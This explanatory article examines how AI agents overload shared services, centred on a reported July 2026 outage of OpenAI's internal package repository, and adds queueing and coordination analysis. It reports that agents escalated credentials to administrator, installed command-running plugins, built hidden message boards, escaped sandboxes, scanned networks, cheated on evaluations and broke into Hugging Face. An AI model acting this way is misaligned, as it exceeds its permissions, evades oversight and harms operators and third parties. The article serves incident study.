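# How AI agents with administrator access overload and disrupt shared computer systems, and why the cause is hard to establish

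## Shared services, administrator rights and unintended side effects

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, running commands and operating other software. Organisations that build or use agents often run thousands at once, all depending on a few shared internal systems, such as databases and stores of software. Such a system can fail when the agents' combined demand exceeds its capacity, or when an agent with administrator rights changes how it works. Everyone who needs the system then loses access to it, including people whose work has nothing to do with agents. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported one such case from July 2026, in which sustained heavy activity by agents under test made an internal store of software packages unavailable. Engineers can usually tell quickly that a system like this is down. They need longer to establish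 which activity brought it down and whether the agents intended that result or caused it while pursuing something else, and sometimes the evidence is insufficient to tell.

### Agents, sandboxes and the services they share

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses features that most agents share: some independence in planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. In practice, an agent works in a loop. The model receives a task and writes a command, a surrounding program runs the command and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The loop ends when the model indicates that the task is finished or reaches a limit on time or steps. While a chatbot gives one reply to a question, an agent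 asked to repair a program may issue hundreds of commands, many of which connect to other systems.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it chooses its own steps. Administrator rights enlarge an agent's action-space but don't change its autonomy. Autonomy also makes it harder to reconstruct events later. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) grades autonomy on five levels and describes systems at the top level as hard to audit.

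Because nobody checks the model's commands in advance, developers usually run agents inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can write files, install software and break things without affecting anything outside. Before the July outage, OpenAI gave each run its own container, a lightweight sandbox with separate files and processes. The container had a command line, Python, a browser and the means to install packages. OpenAI controlled its network connections separately, with stricter rules for some tasks than for others.

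A sandbox with no connections would be of little use for most programming work. Modern software consists largely of packages, which are bundles of reusable code, and a new container often lacks some that its task requires. An ordinary computer would download them from public registries on the internet, but OpenAI designed its containers to download them from internal mirrors. One of these was Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog that OpenAI ran for its agents. This design was meant to reduce direct contact with the outside and make operations more reliable.

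Blocking access to the public package registries also concentrated demand on a few internal systems, because agents still needed as many packages as before. Every run starts in a fresh container, so ten thousand runs that use the same library may request it ten thousand times unless the operator has built it into the container.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study for the independent evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe experiments at OpenAI that began on July 8 and launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents fully from one another, but their separate sandboxes shared one instance of Artifactory, a package repository. As the researchers understand it, Artifactory does not keep different users' activity apart, so agents could see traces of packages that other agents had installed.

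A package repository is a shared service, meaning an internal system that many jobs and people depend on at once. Other examples include databases, login systems, job schedulers and the web cache through which some OpenAI workloads reached the internet.

### Levels of access

What a user can do to a shared service depends on the rights that the service recognises. Five levels matter for agents:

- An anonymous user, who has no login, can read whatever the service leaves open to everyone.
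- The holder of an ordinary credential can do what one account's work requires, such as downloading packages, and the service's records show that account's name.
- The holder of a shared credential can do the same, but many agents or jobs use the one login, and the records show them all as a single user.
- A service administrator can change the service's settings, accounts, stored content and limits.
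- A cluster administrator can start, stop, inspect and alter nearly everything on the group of machines where that service and others run.

A shared credential gives an agent no more power than an ordinary one, but it changes what the operator can see and do. An operator who notices one agent behind a shared login putting too much load on the service cannot block that login without also cutting off every other job that uses it. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same Artifactory credential, by design.

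The lower levels also permit more than their names suggest. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could leave messages for one another in Artifactory with only the minimum permissions needed to install a package. An ordinary login, without administrator rights, is also enough to send a service too many requests.

An agent can get administrator rights in two ways. The operator may grant them for a job, such as clearing old files or repairing a faulty setting, but the rights may be broader than the job requires, or the instruction vaguer than it looked. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a pattern in which a coding agent with broad file access and an ambiguous instruction to clean up wipes directories in a live system. The agent may also obtain the rights against the operator's intention. In late June 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI used a previously unknown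 flaw in Artifactory to turn their shared credential into an administrator credential.

An agent that was granted administrator rights and one that gave itself those rights can end up with identical powers and produce identical traffic. The person who granted the rights can usually say what they were for and may expect some unusual activity while the job runs. If the agent gave itself the rights, nobody at the company expects it to have them, and staff may mistake its changes to accounts and settings for a colleague's work until someone asks around.

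### Load, saturation and outage

Load is the demand that users place on a service, measured in requests, data moved, storage or processing time. Capacity is the most load the service can handle while still responding acceptably. A service has several capacities, and the first one reached limits the whole service. For example, a repository with a full disk will refuse new files even if its processors are idle. A service is saturated when load reaches capacity. If load keeps rising, requests arrive faster than the service can finish them, so queues grow, responses slow down and requests begin to fail. An outage is a period when the service is unavailable to its users.

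Saturation often leads to an outage, but each can occur without the other. A saturated service may keep running for hours, though slowly for everyone. A service with very little load can still be out because someone switched it off, as OpenAI itself did with Artifactory on July 5 after responders found the unauthorised administrator access.

How long the harm lasts also depends on which resource ran out. A backlog of requests usually clears once the agents stop, but a full disk stays full until someone deletes something. The harm can therefore continue for days after the agents stop, and by then the agents responsible may no longer exist.

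### What makes an outage a side effect

A side effect is harm to a system that results from an agent's activity but is not the agent's goal. In a denial-of-service attack, by contrast, the attacker sends traffic in order to stop others from using the service. Sabotage is also intentional, but the damage may be to data or equipment as well as to availability. An ordinary software fault is unintended, like a side effect, but it doesn't require unusual activity. An error in the service's own code or settings makes it fail under demand that it should have handled.

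An outage can result from both a software fault and a side effect of the agents' work. For example, heavy agent traffic may trigger a defect that has lain dormant for years.

As a rough test, a harm is a side effect if the agent would have achieved its purposes just as well, or better, without it. The test applies whether or not the agent had permission to use the service, so an agent can break into a service deliberately and still crash it as a side effect. This is plausibly what happened with the OpenAI agents, since they were using Artifactory to exchange notes and an outage prevented them from doing so.

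Three invented cases show how much the definition covers. In the first, an agent is waiting for a file to appear in a repository and checks for it every 50 milliseconds when once a minute would do. That is twenty requests a second, which most services can easily handle. A thousand copies of the agent send twenty thousand a second, against about seventeen if each checked once a minute, and the repository goes down. This is a clear case of a side effect, because the agents needed the repository to work and the outage blocked them along with everyone else.

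An agent that runs out of disk space might delete a directory of old packages that another team's work depends on. The agent deletes the packages deliberately, to finish its task, but the other team's loss doesn't help it, because it would gain the same space if nobody needed them. The loss is therefore a side effect of a deliberate act. If the agent instead deletes the packages so that a rival's job will fail and its own will rank higher, its plan depends on the loss, and the act is sabotage even though the final goal is only a good score. So "goal" in the definition has to include an agent's intermediate aims.

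The hardest case is an agent that notes in its written reasoning that its traffic will crash the service, but continues because the task is nearly done. By the definition, the crash is still a side effect, since it does nothing for the task. Many people will reasonably find that too lenient, because a human contractor who did the same would not be excused for saying the crash was never the purpose. The definition sorts harms by aim, regardless of how much the agent foresaw. A foreseen side effect still differs from an attack, because this agent would presumably accept a slower method that finished the task, while an attacker would not. It is also much worse than the polling agent's blunder, though the repository's own records may look alike in both cases because they include the agent's requests but not its reasons for making them.

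### Resource exhaustion in taxonomies of agent risk

Researchers and standards bodies have published several classifications of what can go wrong with agents. Most include resource exhaustion, but they nearly always describe it as something an outsider causes.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, lists "Resource Overload" as the fourth of seventeen threats in *Agentic AI* (2025). It occurs when "attackers deliberately exhaust an AI agent's computational power, memory ...". An attacker triggers each of the four example scenarios. OWASP's page *Input threats* also classifies AI resource exhaustion as a threat in which an attacker crafts inputs to a deployed system. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, publishes a catalogue of attack techniques. Its entry *Agentic Resource Consumption* describes adversaries coercing an agent into making resource-intensive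 tool calls or endlessly delegating tasks to itself.

In these accounts, the agent is the victim of an attack or at most the instrument of one. At OpenAI, the agents generated the load that harmed a service run by OpenAI itself. The mechanisms described in these accounts still apply reasonably well. OWASP observes that agents can trigger their own tasks and start additional processes, which multiplies resource consumption. This can happen without an attacker.

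The academic literature also tends to focus on attackers. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and groups the threats into 32 families. It classes resource exhaustion as a systemic threat to the availability of infrastructure, and its definition begins "Attackers consume". It covers misaligned behaviour, in which an agent departs from its intended constraints, only where somebody induced it, implanted it or could exploit it. That boundary is reasonable for a survey of security threats, but it leaves out an agent that overloads a service while honestly pursuing its task. OWASP's seventh threat, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", comes closer because it can arise without direct malicious input. However, that entry concerns strategies for evading constraints, so it doesn't cover an agent that merely polls a service too often.

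Zhang and Jiang count an agent's actions as "owner-harm" if the organisation that deployed it ends up worse off and at least one of the actions was a cause. Worse off means that $U_O(s') < U_O(s_0)$, where $U_O$ measures how good a state is for the owner $O$, and $s_0$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the agent acted. This basic definition requires neither an attacker nor intent, so an accidental outage can qualify. But an agent that crashes a service and also completes something more valuable does no owner-harm by this definition, because the owner is better off on balance. None of their eight categories of owner-harm, which range from leaked credentials to destroyed assets, is for overload.

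*Agents of Chaos* (2026) provides evidence that the problem occurs outside threat models. In the study, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory, sometimes benignly and sometimes adversarially. The agents had email accounts, file systems and a command line. The researchers recorded failures that included denial-of-service conditions and uncontrolled resource consumption. Because they were looking for failures, the study cannot show how often these happen in ordinary work.

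The clearest exception to the pattern is IMDA's framework, which lists "disruption to connected systems" as a separate type of risk. It says that agents that malfunction or are compromised can cause such disruption, for example by overwhelming a system with requests. It is referring to external systems. In its guidance on rating the risk of a particular use, the framework warns that an agent with access to third parties' systems may disrupt them with too many requests, and contrasts this with an agent confined to "sandboxed or internal tools". Artifactory at OpenAI was an internal tool, and the agents reached it from sandboxes.

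## The package repository outage at OpenAI in July 2026

Almost everything public about the Artifactory outage comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026, more than seven weeks after the event. The report is mainly about a later and more serious incident, in which agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It covers the outage in about a page, as background. OpenAI had first named Artifactory publicly on July 28, but only to explain how the agents had reached the internet (Fortune, 2026).

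OpenAI's investigators worked backwards from the break-in. They reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs of agents across millions of past runs, and dated and connected events that staff had overlooked or had noticed separately at the time. OpenAI identifies three occasions before July 8 when staff saw part of what the agents were doing: in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. Most of the rest of the chronology appears to have been reconstructed later.

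### From a stray file to a message board

At 07:59 UTC on April 20, an agent wrote a file of its own to Artifactory. OpenAI doesn't say what the file contained or why the agent wrote it. OpenAI describes this as the earliest confirmed write of 2026 in that copy of Artifactory, so there may have been earlier ones that the investigators couldn't confirm.

OpenAI's main narrative starts later, on May 8, with an agent in a training run. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents in Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material for it. The attempt failed but left a file in the repository. OpenAI's table of events puts the first stray file eighteen days earlier, though someone who read only the narrative could take this one for the first.

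On May 12, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and saved a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" This is the first file that OpenAI identifies as a message to other agents. From the next day, agents exploring the repository found notes like this and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board, which the agents could build using only their shared credential.

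On May 26, agents used information from the board to reach the internet through Artifactory, although their sandboxes were supposed to block internet access. The same day, agents in an unrelated workload used the web cache and login tokens they had found exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face.

Around this time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed unauthorized internet access and an agent using the message board. This is the earliest record of anyone at the company noticing this activity, and the board stayed open afterward. OpenAI doesn't identify the team, specify which route to the internet the team had seen, or say what it did next, such as whether it told the security staff.

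The software developer Simon Willison published a timeline of the talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference about the incident. According to that timeline, OpenAI began training an experimental, "highly persistent" model on June 11. The model had access to Artifactory, so it could benefit from notes that earlier agents had left there. By June 17, agents were also communicating back and forth on a second copy of Artifactory. OpenAI gives no further details about that copy.

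### Administrator access and the alert of June 27

The agents that later took control of Artifactory were attempting ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block hacking in its public products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of the 898 tasks remain unsolved by any model despite many attempts, and some may be impossible. Agents working on these tasks had a strong reason to look for help elsewhere, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were from this unsolved group.

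The agents obtained administrator credentials at 20:15 UTC on June 26, through a flaw in how Artifactory renewed logins. By 20:37, agents had created two accounts with administrator rights, and at 23:01 they added a plugin, a script that extends what the service can do. Agents are first confirmed to have used a plugin to run commands on the service on June 29. Agents therefore held administrator rights for about eight days before the outage. OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed the new accounts during that time.

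On June 27, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep in the research environment, which is a scan of many machines to find out which services on them respond. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation. By OpenAI's account, they linked the scanning to the use of Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

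OpenAI doesn't give the reasons for that advice. A likely reason is that ExploitGym's tasks involve hacking, so a scan that would suggest an intruder almost anywhere else had an innocent explanation here. But that doesn't fully explain the scan, because the tasks involve attacking an assigned piece of software and don't require surveying OpenAI's research network.

It is also unclear how much the responders understood. OpenAI's sentence about June 27 could mean that they recognised the message board that day, or that OpenAI, which knew by August what the board was, described the activity in terms that nobody had used in June. The first reading is more natural, and if it is right, the people who handled the alert had already found something that the leaders of the July response did not know about. Either way, the responders seem to have missed the administrator accounts that agents had created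 the day before, since OpenAI presents unauthorised administrator access as a new discovery on July 5.

### The outage and the rebuild

The heavy activity continued for another week, and late on July 4 Artifactory became unavailable.

OpenAI describes the cause in slightly different ways. In the heading of the relevant passage, it describes the compromise of Artifactory as "leading to an outage". In the text below, it attributes the failure to "sustained high-volume agent activity". In the table of events, it states only that the outage followed such activity. In Willison's timeline, agent activity resulting from the June 26 compromise overloaded the service. These accounts are compatible, but they differ in how much they emphasize administrator access and the amount of traffic. None establishes whether the agents needed administrator rights to bring the service down.

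On July 5, OpenAI's monitoring systems raised an alert. Staff seem to have first treated the problem as a failed service to restore, because according to the 19:50 UTC entry in OpenAI's table, responders noticed unusual activity "during recovery" and then opened a security incident.

The responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories, plugins that could run commands, and related configuration changes. This was evidence that someone other than the service's administrators had been administering it. Agents had created two unauthorised accounts on June 26, but OpenAI mentions only one when describing what the responders found, so it is unclear whether they had also found the second at this point.

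Later on July 5, OpenAI took the compromised system offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, which was still the evening of July 5 in California, and responders began directing traffic to it. Over the same two days, OpenAI made three changes to reduce what agents could do:

- It removed the shared credential from new research workloads.
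- It blocked the parts of Artifactory that contained the flaw.
- It restricted the types of request that agents could send.

OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. It doesn't say when it paused them.

### What the responders found and what their leaders missed

OpenAI's later investigation confirmed the responders' conclusion that Artifactory had suffered an administrator-level compromise, and traced the compromise back to June 26. The responders' repair of the flaw that allowed it also seems to have worked. Agents that tried to regain administrator rights on July 9 failed, and those that succeeded on July 13 used a different flaw.

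An internal team had seen the message board in late May, and the June 27 responders had probably seen it too. But OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the board existed or recognize the significance of the agents' communication.

Removing the unauthorised administrator account and closing the flaw that made it possible would be a natural response, but an incomplete repair. Agents had built the board in May with ordinary credentials, so closing the June 26 flaw could not by itself stop them from building another. They also used the board to pass on what they had learned. On the morning of June 26, hours before the compromise, they were sharing a technique for making Artifactory send requests on their behalf. What one agent discovered could therefore remain available after its run ended, and removing an account would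 not remove that knowledge from the others.

The rebuild replaced the server but did not change the models. OpenAI later found that training had, in rare cases, rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, including in the persistent model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion. It also found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common during one of that model's training runs. Part of the training took place while the first board was open. When OpenAI restarted its evaluations, the new Artifactory contained none of the old notes, but agents running on this model were still likely to look for somewhere to leave new ones.

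OpenAI's explanation is that behaviour of this kind does not always fit existing categories of safety or security incident, though it concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The explanation is reasonable for late May, when agents leaving each other requests for missing files was new and looked fairly harmless. It is weaker for July because, if the natural reading of the June 27 episode is correct, responders had already connected the board with scanning of the internal network. Still, the responders on July 5 were dealing with a broken service and an unauthorised administrator, and odd files in a package repository could easily have seemed the smaller problem.

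### The board's return

The new restrictions appeared to work at first. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, a little under 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the public internet again, starting with an open-source project's bug tracker.

The first message on a new board followed at 16:01 UTC that day. Agents had previously written notes in files, but now they put messages in folder names. Wijk and colleagues found that the board that became the main one began around five hours after the first. OpenAI did not shut down this communication until July 20, when responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

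Between July 11 and 13, agents that had coordinated through the new board broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for material related to the evaluation. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed it publicly the next day.

### What OpenAI has not published

Four basic facts about the July 4 outage are missing from OpenAI's account:

- How much traffic the agents sent. OpenAI calls the activity high-volume but gives no request rate for the days before the outage, and no normal rate to compare it with. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the later board, but those date from after the rebuild and are not a measure of the earlier load.
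- Which resource ran out. Disk space, memory, processing time and database connections are all possible. So is a fault in Artifactory that the traffic set off before any of these reached its limit.
- How long the outage lasted. OpenAI gives no hour for the start. If "late on July 4" means between 6 p.m. and midnight, in either UTC or California time, then roughly 18 to 31 hours passed before the rebuilt service came online. Part of that was OpenAI's deliberate shutdown, and the old service may have worked for some of the time before it.
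- Which work stopped. OpenAI states that the agents' activity did not affect its products or their availability, so the disruption presumably fell on research. OpenAI names no training or evaluation run that failed or had to wait. July 4 was a Saturday and a public holiday, so fewer employees than usual may have needed the service, though automated runs could have continued.

OpenAI also does not say whether the second copy of Artifactory stayed up, or whether runs could have used it. If they could, the outage may have disrupted very little work, but if every run that needed a new package had to wait for the rebuild, it may have delayed much of the research programme for most of a day.

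The independent investigation does not settle any of this. Its agreed scope began on June 26, but virtually all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed date from July 7 or later, and checking the claims in OpenAI's report was not part of their task. Willison's timeline draws on OpenAI's own talk. The claim that agent activity caused the outage therefore depends on OpenAI's own account. There is no obvious reason to doubt it, since the admission makes the company look bad, but outsiders can't check it against the service's records.

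Legal action has not yet supplied the missing details either. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. In the introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their testing environment. The allegation is unproven, but OpenAI's own account of late May and June 27 gives it some support. The introduction also mentions an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems, but it gives no date for that attack and no figures for the July 4 outage.

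The state may not have such figures. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and continues to share information with the attorney general's office.

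In its complaint, the state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 of these cases, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). It is unclear whether either number includes the events that led to the July 4 outage.

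## How the activity of many agents overloads a shared service

Outsiders don't have traffic figures from the days before July 4, so they can't reconstruct how agents overloaded Artifactory. But engineers understand how services in general become overloaded, and simple arithmetic explains much of it.

### Delay near capacity

The simplest model of a busy service is one server with a queue in front of it. Requests arrive at an average rate of λ per second, and the server can finish an average of μ per second. As long as λ is below μ, the mean time that a request spends in the system, including both the wait and the work itself, is

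$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

For a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second, the formula gives these values:

| Requests arriving per second | Capacity in use | Mean time in the system | Mean number of requests in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80% | 5 ms | 4 |
| 950 | 95% | 20 ms | 19 |
| 990 | 99% | 100 ms | 99 |

Between the first row and the last, traffic rises by about 24% and delay rises twentyfold, because delay depends on spare capacity, which falls from 200 requests a second to 10. Requests arrive unevenly, and a server cannot save idle time for busy moments, so it needs spare capacity to clear each small cluster of arrivals.

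The formula no longer applies at or above 1,000 requests a second, because the queue never settles at a stable length. If 1,100 requests arrive each second, the queue grows by 100 a second. After ten minutes, 60,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will take about a minute to reach the front.

The model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, and that the gaps between requests and the time needed to handle each one both follow an exponential distribution, a standard way to describe random durations. It also assumes a single server that takes requests in order, a queue with unlimited room, users who never give up, and rates that stay constant long enough for the averages to settle. No real package repository meets all these conditions. In most cases where they don't hold, delays still rise steeply near capacity, but their exact lengths differ from the model's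 predictions.

The formula's assumption that requests arrive independently is the one least likely to hold for agents. Suppose a research team launches 10,000 agents at once, and each starts by requesting one package from the server above. Averaged over an hour, that is fewer than three requests a second, for which the formula predicts a delay of about one millisecond. But the requests all arrive together, so the server needs ten seconds to finish them, and the average agent waits five. If the agents' software times out after three seconds, about 7,000 of the 10,000 requests fail, even though the server is idle for nearly all of the hour.

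### Retries that outlast a surge

Most programs that depend on a remote service set a timeout, and many resend the request when the timeout expires. Resending is sensible when a single request is lost, but when the service is overloaded, the repeated requests add to the load.

The same server can comfortably handle 800 new jobs a second. Each job makes up to four attempts and waits one second for an answer each time. If a brief surge leaves 5,000 requests in the queue, which is five seconds of work, every request reaches the front after the program that sent it has stopped waiting. The server still processes the request, but the answer goes unused. Since no attempt succeeds in time, every job makes all four, so 800 jobs a second become 3,200 requests a second and the queue keeps growing even after the surge has ended.

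Researchers who study large computer systems call this a metastable failure. Under the same outside demand, the system can remain either healthy or failed. A trigger pushes it into the failed state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. In the example, waiting for traffic to return to normal doesn't help, because traffic from new jobs is already normal. The operators would have to cut new jobs below 250 a second, under a third of the usual number, to make the queue shrink. They could instead stop the retries or discard the whole queue. The server could then answer 800 requests a second within milliseconds again, as long as the failed jobs did not all come back at once.

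The loop is weaker in most real systems than in this example, because many programs wait longer after each failed attempt and many servers drop a request once its sender has disconnected.

Losing a cache can start a loop similar to the one retries cause. Many services keep a cache, a store of recent answers that reduces the load on the database. Suppose the cache answers 720 of 800 requests a second, which leaves 80 for a database that can handle 300. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives all 800 and falls behind until most requests time out. A request that times out may put nothing back in the cache, so the cache can stay nearly empty and the database overloaded. GitHub, a widely used platform for storing and sharing code, describes both effects in its April 2026 post *An update on GitHub availability*. It says that at high scale, "cache misses become database load" and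 "retries amplify traffic".

Agents can add another layer of retries. If a package installer makes four attempts before it reports an error, and the agent responds by running the installer twice more, one missing package produces twelve requests. The agent may then look for the package by another route through the same repository. Some agents wait instead. Wijk and colleagues describe one that lost access to an outside service around July 13, guessed from the error that heavy activity had overwhelmed the service, and decided to wait until it recovered. OpenAI doesn't say whether retries contributed to the July 4 outage.

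### Agents that keep looking

An agent that can't find a file often tries something else and may keep trying until its budget runs out, whereas a conventional script usually stops with an error message.

The budgets in OpenAI's July evaluations were sometimes large enough for an agent to run for many days. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs in ExploitGym cannot be exploited through the flaw the task specifies. If a third of tasks were impossible, and an agent spent an hour on each possible task and three days on each impossible one, the impossible tasks would account for about 97% of agents' total running time. These durations are invented, but whenever failure takes much longer than success, most of the load on shared services will come from agents that are making no progress.

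Those agents also use services in unusual ways. In one small example, the May 8 spreadsheet task, an agent without internet access tried to make Artifactory fetch documents for it. The agent would have had no reason to probe the repository if the documents had been available. An agent that is stuck may search everything it can reach, including parts of a service that ordinary users seldom touch and engineers have never tested under heavy use.

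Agents also add load while they wait for messages. A package repository isn't designed to notify one user when another leaves a message, so agents that used Artifactory to communicate had to keep checking. In one exchange that Wijk and colleagues reproduce, an agent asks another to run an automatic check and offers to do the same in return. The wording suggests a check every five seconds, with a new upload whenever a file is missing or wrong. At that interval, one agent would make 17,280 checks a day, and it can do so with a background script that runs while the model works on something else.

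### What accumulated in the rebuilt repository

The only detailed measurements of how agents filled OpenAI's repository were taken after the July 4 outage and do not measure the outage itself. They are based on the contents of one cache area, which OpenAI copied from the rebuilt server on July 20. No comparable count of the old server's contents is public.

The July 20 copy contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million had names beginning with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages. Wijk and colleagues identified most of these (1,048,169) as fragments of 5,855 files, about 179 per file, rather than ordinary messages.

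Agents on this board wrote their messages in folder names, which are not designed to store data and can hold only a limited number of characters. To share a file, an agent converted it to text, cut the text into fragments and created a folder for each one. An upload that would normally take one request therefore took 179 on average, and left the repository with as many folders to track. About two-fifths of the fragments belonged to files that the investigators could identify but not fully decode because they were incomplete or corrupted, so some of that traffic may have been useless even to the agents.

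The other 18.8 million or so entries looked like by-products of the agents' searching. From a random sample, Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 90% related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks, mostly through attempts to reach web addresses connected with the evaluations. They had the impression that fewer than 5% resembled the ordinary results of legitimate use. These percentages are rough because an AI model drew the sample and the inspection was brief, but even a large error would leave normal package traffic as a small minority of the entries.

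Agents added entries at a modest average rate, even though the total was large. Between July 7 and July 13, they created about 1.12 million entries with the message prefix. Nearly all of these must date from after the main board began late on July 8, which gives an average of fewer than three a second. Even the full 20 million, spread over the two weeks between the rebuild and the copy, come to about 17 a second. Activity peaked on July 11, so the rate in the busiest hours was well above these averages. The count also leaves out the many requests that only read entries. Still, a repository that serves thousands of machines should be able to handle writes at this rate. Wijk and colleagues mention no outage of the rebuilt server in the days they studied, which suggests that a board of this size does not inevitably bring down such a service.

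Reading the board probably put more load on the repository than writing to it. Because the messages were in folder names, an agent read them by requesting a list of everything at the repository's top level. At 21:13 UTC on July 9, less than a day after the board began, one agent noted that this list had reached 14 MB, though nobody appears to have checked the figure.

As an illustration, suppose that 500 agents each read a 14 MB listing once a minute. They would move about 117 MB a second, which nearly fills a network connection of one gigabit per second. They would make only about eight requests a second between them, so a graph of request counts would show almost nothing wrong. In general, if $n$ agents each read the listing $f$ times a second, and the listing has $E$ entries of average size $b$, the traffic is

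$$T = n \times f \times E \times b$$

More agents usually write more entries, so $n$ and $E$ tend to rise together. If both double, traffic quadruples, and 1,000 agents reading a 28 MB listing once a minute would move about 467 MB a second. Even with a fixed number of agents, traffic keeps rising as long as they add entries and nobody deletes any.

The number of agents in this illustration is realistic, since roughly 1,200 used the board over several days, though not all at once. The reading interval is a guess. Compression or reading only the start of the listing would reduce the traffic. Agents had some reason to read only the start, because their usual tool sorted names in reverse alphabetical order and the prefix on their messages put them at the top.

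The agents also found a partial remedy. The one that reported the 14 MB listing had created a separate folder as a mailbox and asked for a reply there, but no agent ever used it. About five hours later, another agent, hampered by the number of entries at the top level, came up with the same idea. Other agents copied it, and one reasoned that its own inbox would be smaller than the full list. Agents had put 19,504 messages into mailboxes by the end of July 13. The mailboxes should have reduced the amount of data that each check required, although, as far as the published reasoning shows, no agent intended them to protect Artifactory. Agents may reduce their use of a slow service when it hinders their own work, but they have less reason to do so when the slowness affects only other users.

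### When agents make the same choice

Agents can overload a shared service even when none of them asks for more than it needs. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "competitive resource overreach" for cases in which agents' individually reasonable requests add up to more than a shared resource can supply, even though the resource could have been divided in a way that let the group do its work. In a plain shortage, no division would be enough. How agents choose therefore matters, because a group can fail despite adequate capacity if its members all want the same thing at the same time.

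Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for how much this matters. Let each of $N$ agents send a request in a given second with probability $p$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two agents' decisions. The average total demand is $Np$ whatever the correlation, but its variance, which measures how widely demand swings around that average, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

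A very small correlation between agents' requests makes total demand vary much more in a large group, because its effect is multiplied by the number of agents. Suppose 10,000 agents share a server that can handle 1,000 requests per second, and each agent has an 8% chance of sending a request in any given second, for an average of 800 requests. If the agents decide independently, the standard deviation is about 27 requests, and demand almost never reaches 1,000. With a correlation of 0.01 between any two agents, the standard deviation is about 273, and demand often exceeds 1,000.

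Agents that run the same model on similar instructions may well make correlated decisions. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested this with current models in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). In their simulation, sixteen agents each had one job to complete on either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. When too many agents chose a server, a lottery decided whose jobs it accepted, and the rest had to try again.

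In one version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna controlled the agents, both servers worked normally, and every agent could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. In all twelve groups, all sixteen agents chose A, the ten that A rejected switched to B, and the eight that B rejected went back to A. Each of these rounds overloaded one server and left the other idle. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

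Moving together also increased the number of requests. Each group that saw the counts made 36 requests to complete sixteen jobs, compared with about 29 when the counts were hidden. A perfectly coordinated group would have needed only 16, because half the agents could have chosen to wait during the first round. The counts might have helped a single agent find the less crowded server, but they made the whole group less efficient because every agent drew the same conclusion from them.

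In another part of the study, Ezaki and colleagues tested whether the uniformity itself caused the problem. Server A had failed and recovered, and the agents saw a record showing that it worked again. Agents running on all five models left some capacity unused. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, all nine remaining agents chose A, so A completed six jobs and B none, when the two together could have completed eight. The researchers then gave each agent a number, with no instruction on how to use it. In some groups every member got the same number, and in others the numbers differed. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, different numbers spread the requests over both servers and raised the number of completed jobs. The overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed, so the improvement must have come from weakening the agents' tendency to choose the same server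 as one another.

Small differences in shared text could also change the behavior of nearly a whole group. When the researchers told Haiku agents that A might recover, 1.4% tried it after reading a compact status report and 99.3% after reading a longer version with the same capacity figures. On a real service, a reworded error message or a new line in the documentation might redirect thousands of agents in the same way. The simulation is a limited model of an outage because its servers use no resources to reject excess requests and never slow down or crash. Agents on a real system also reach a given decision at different times because their tasks differ.

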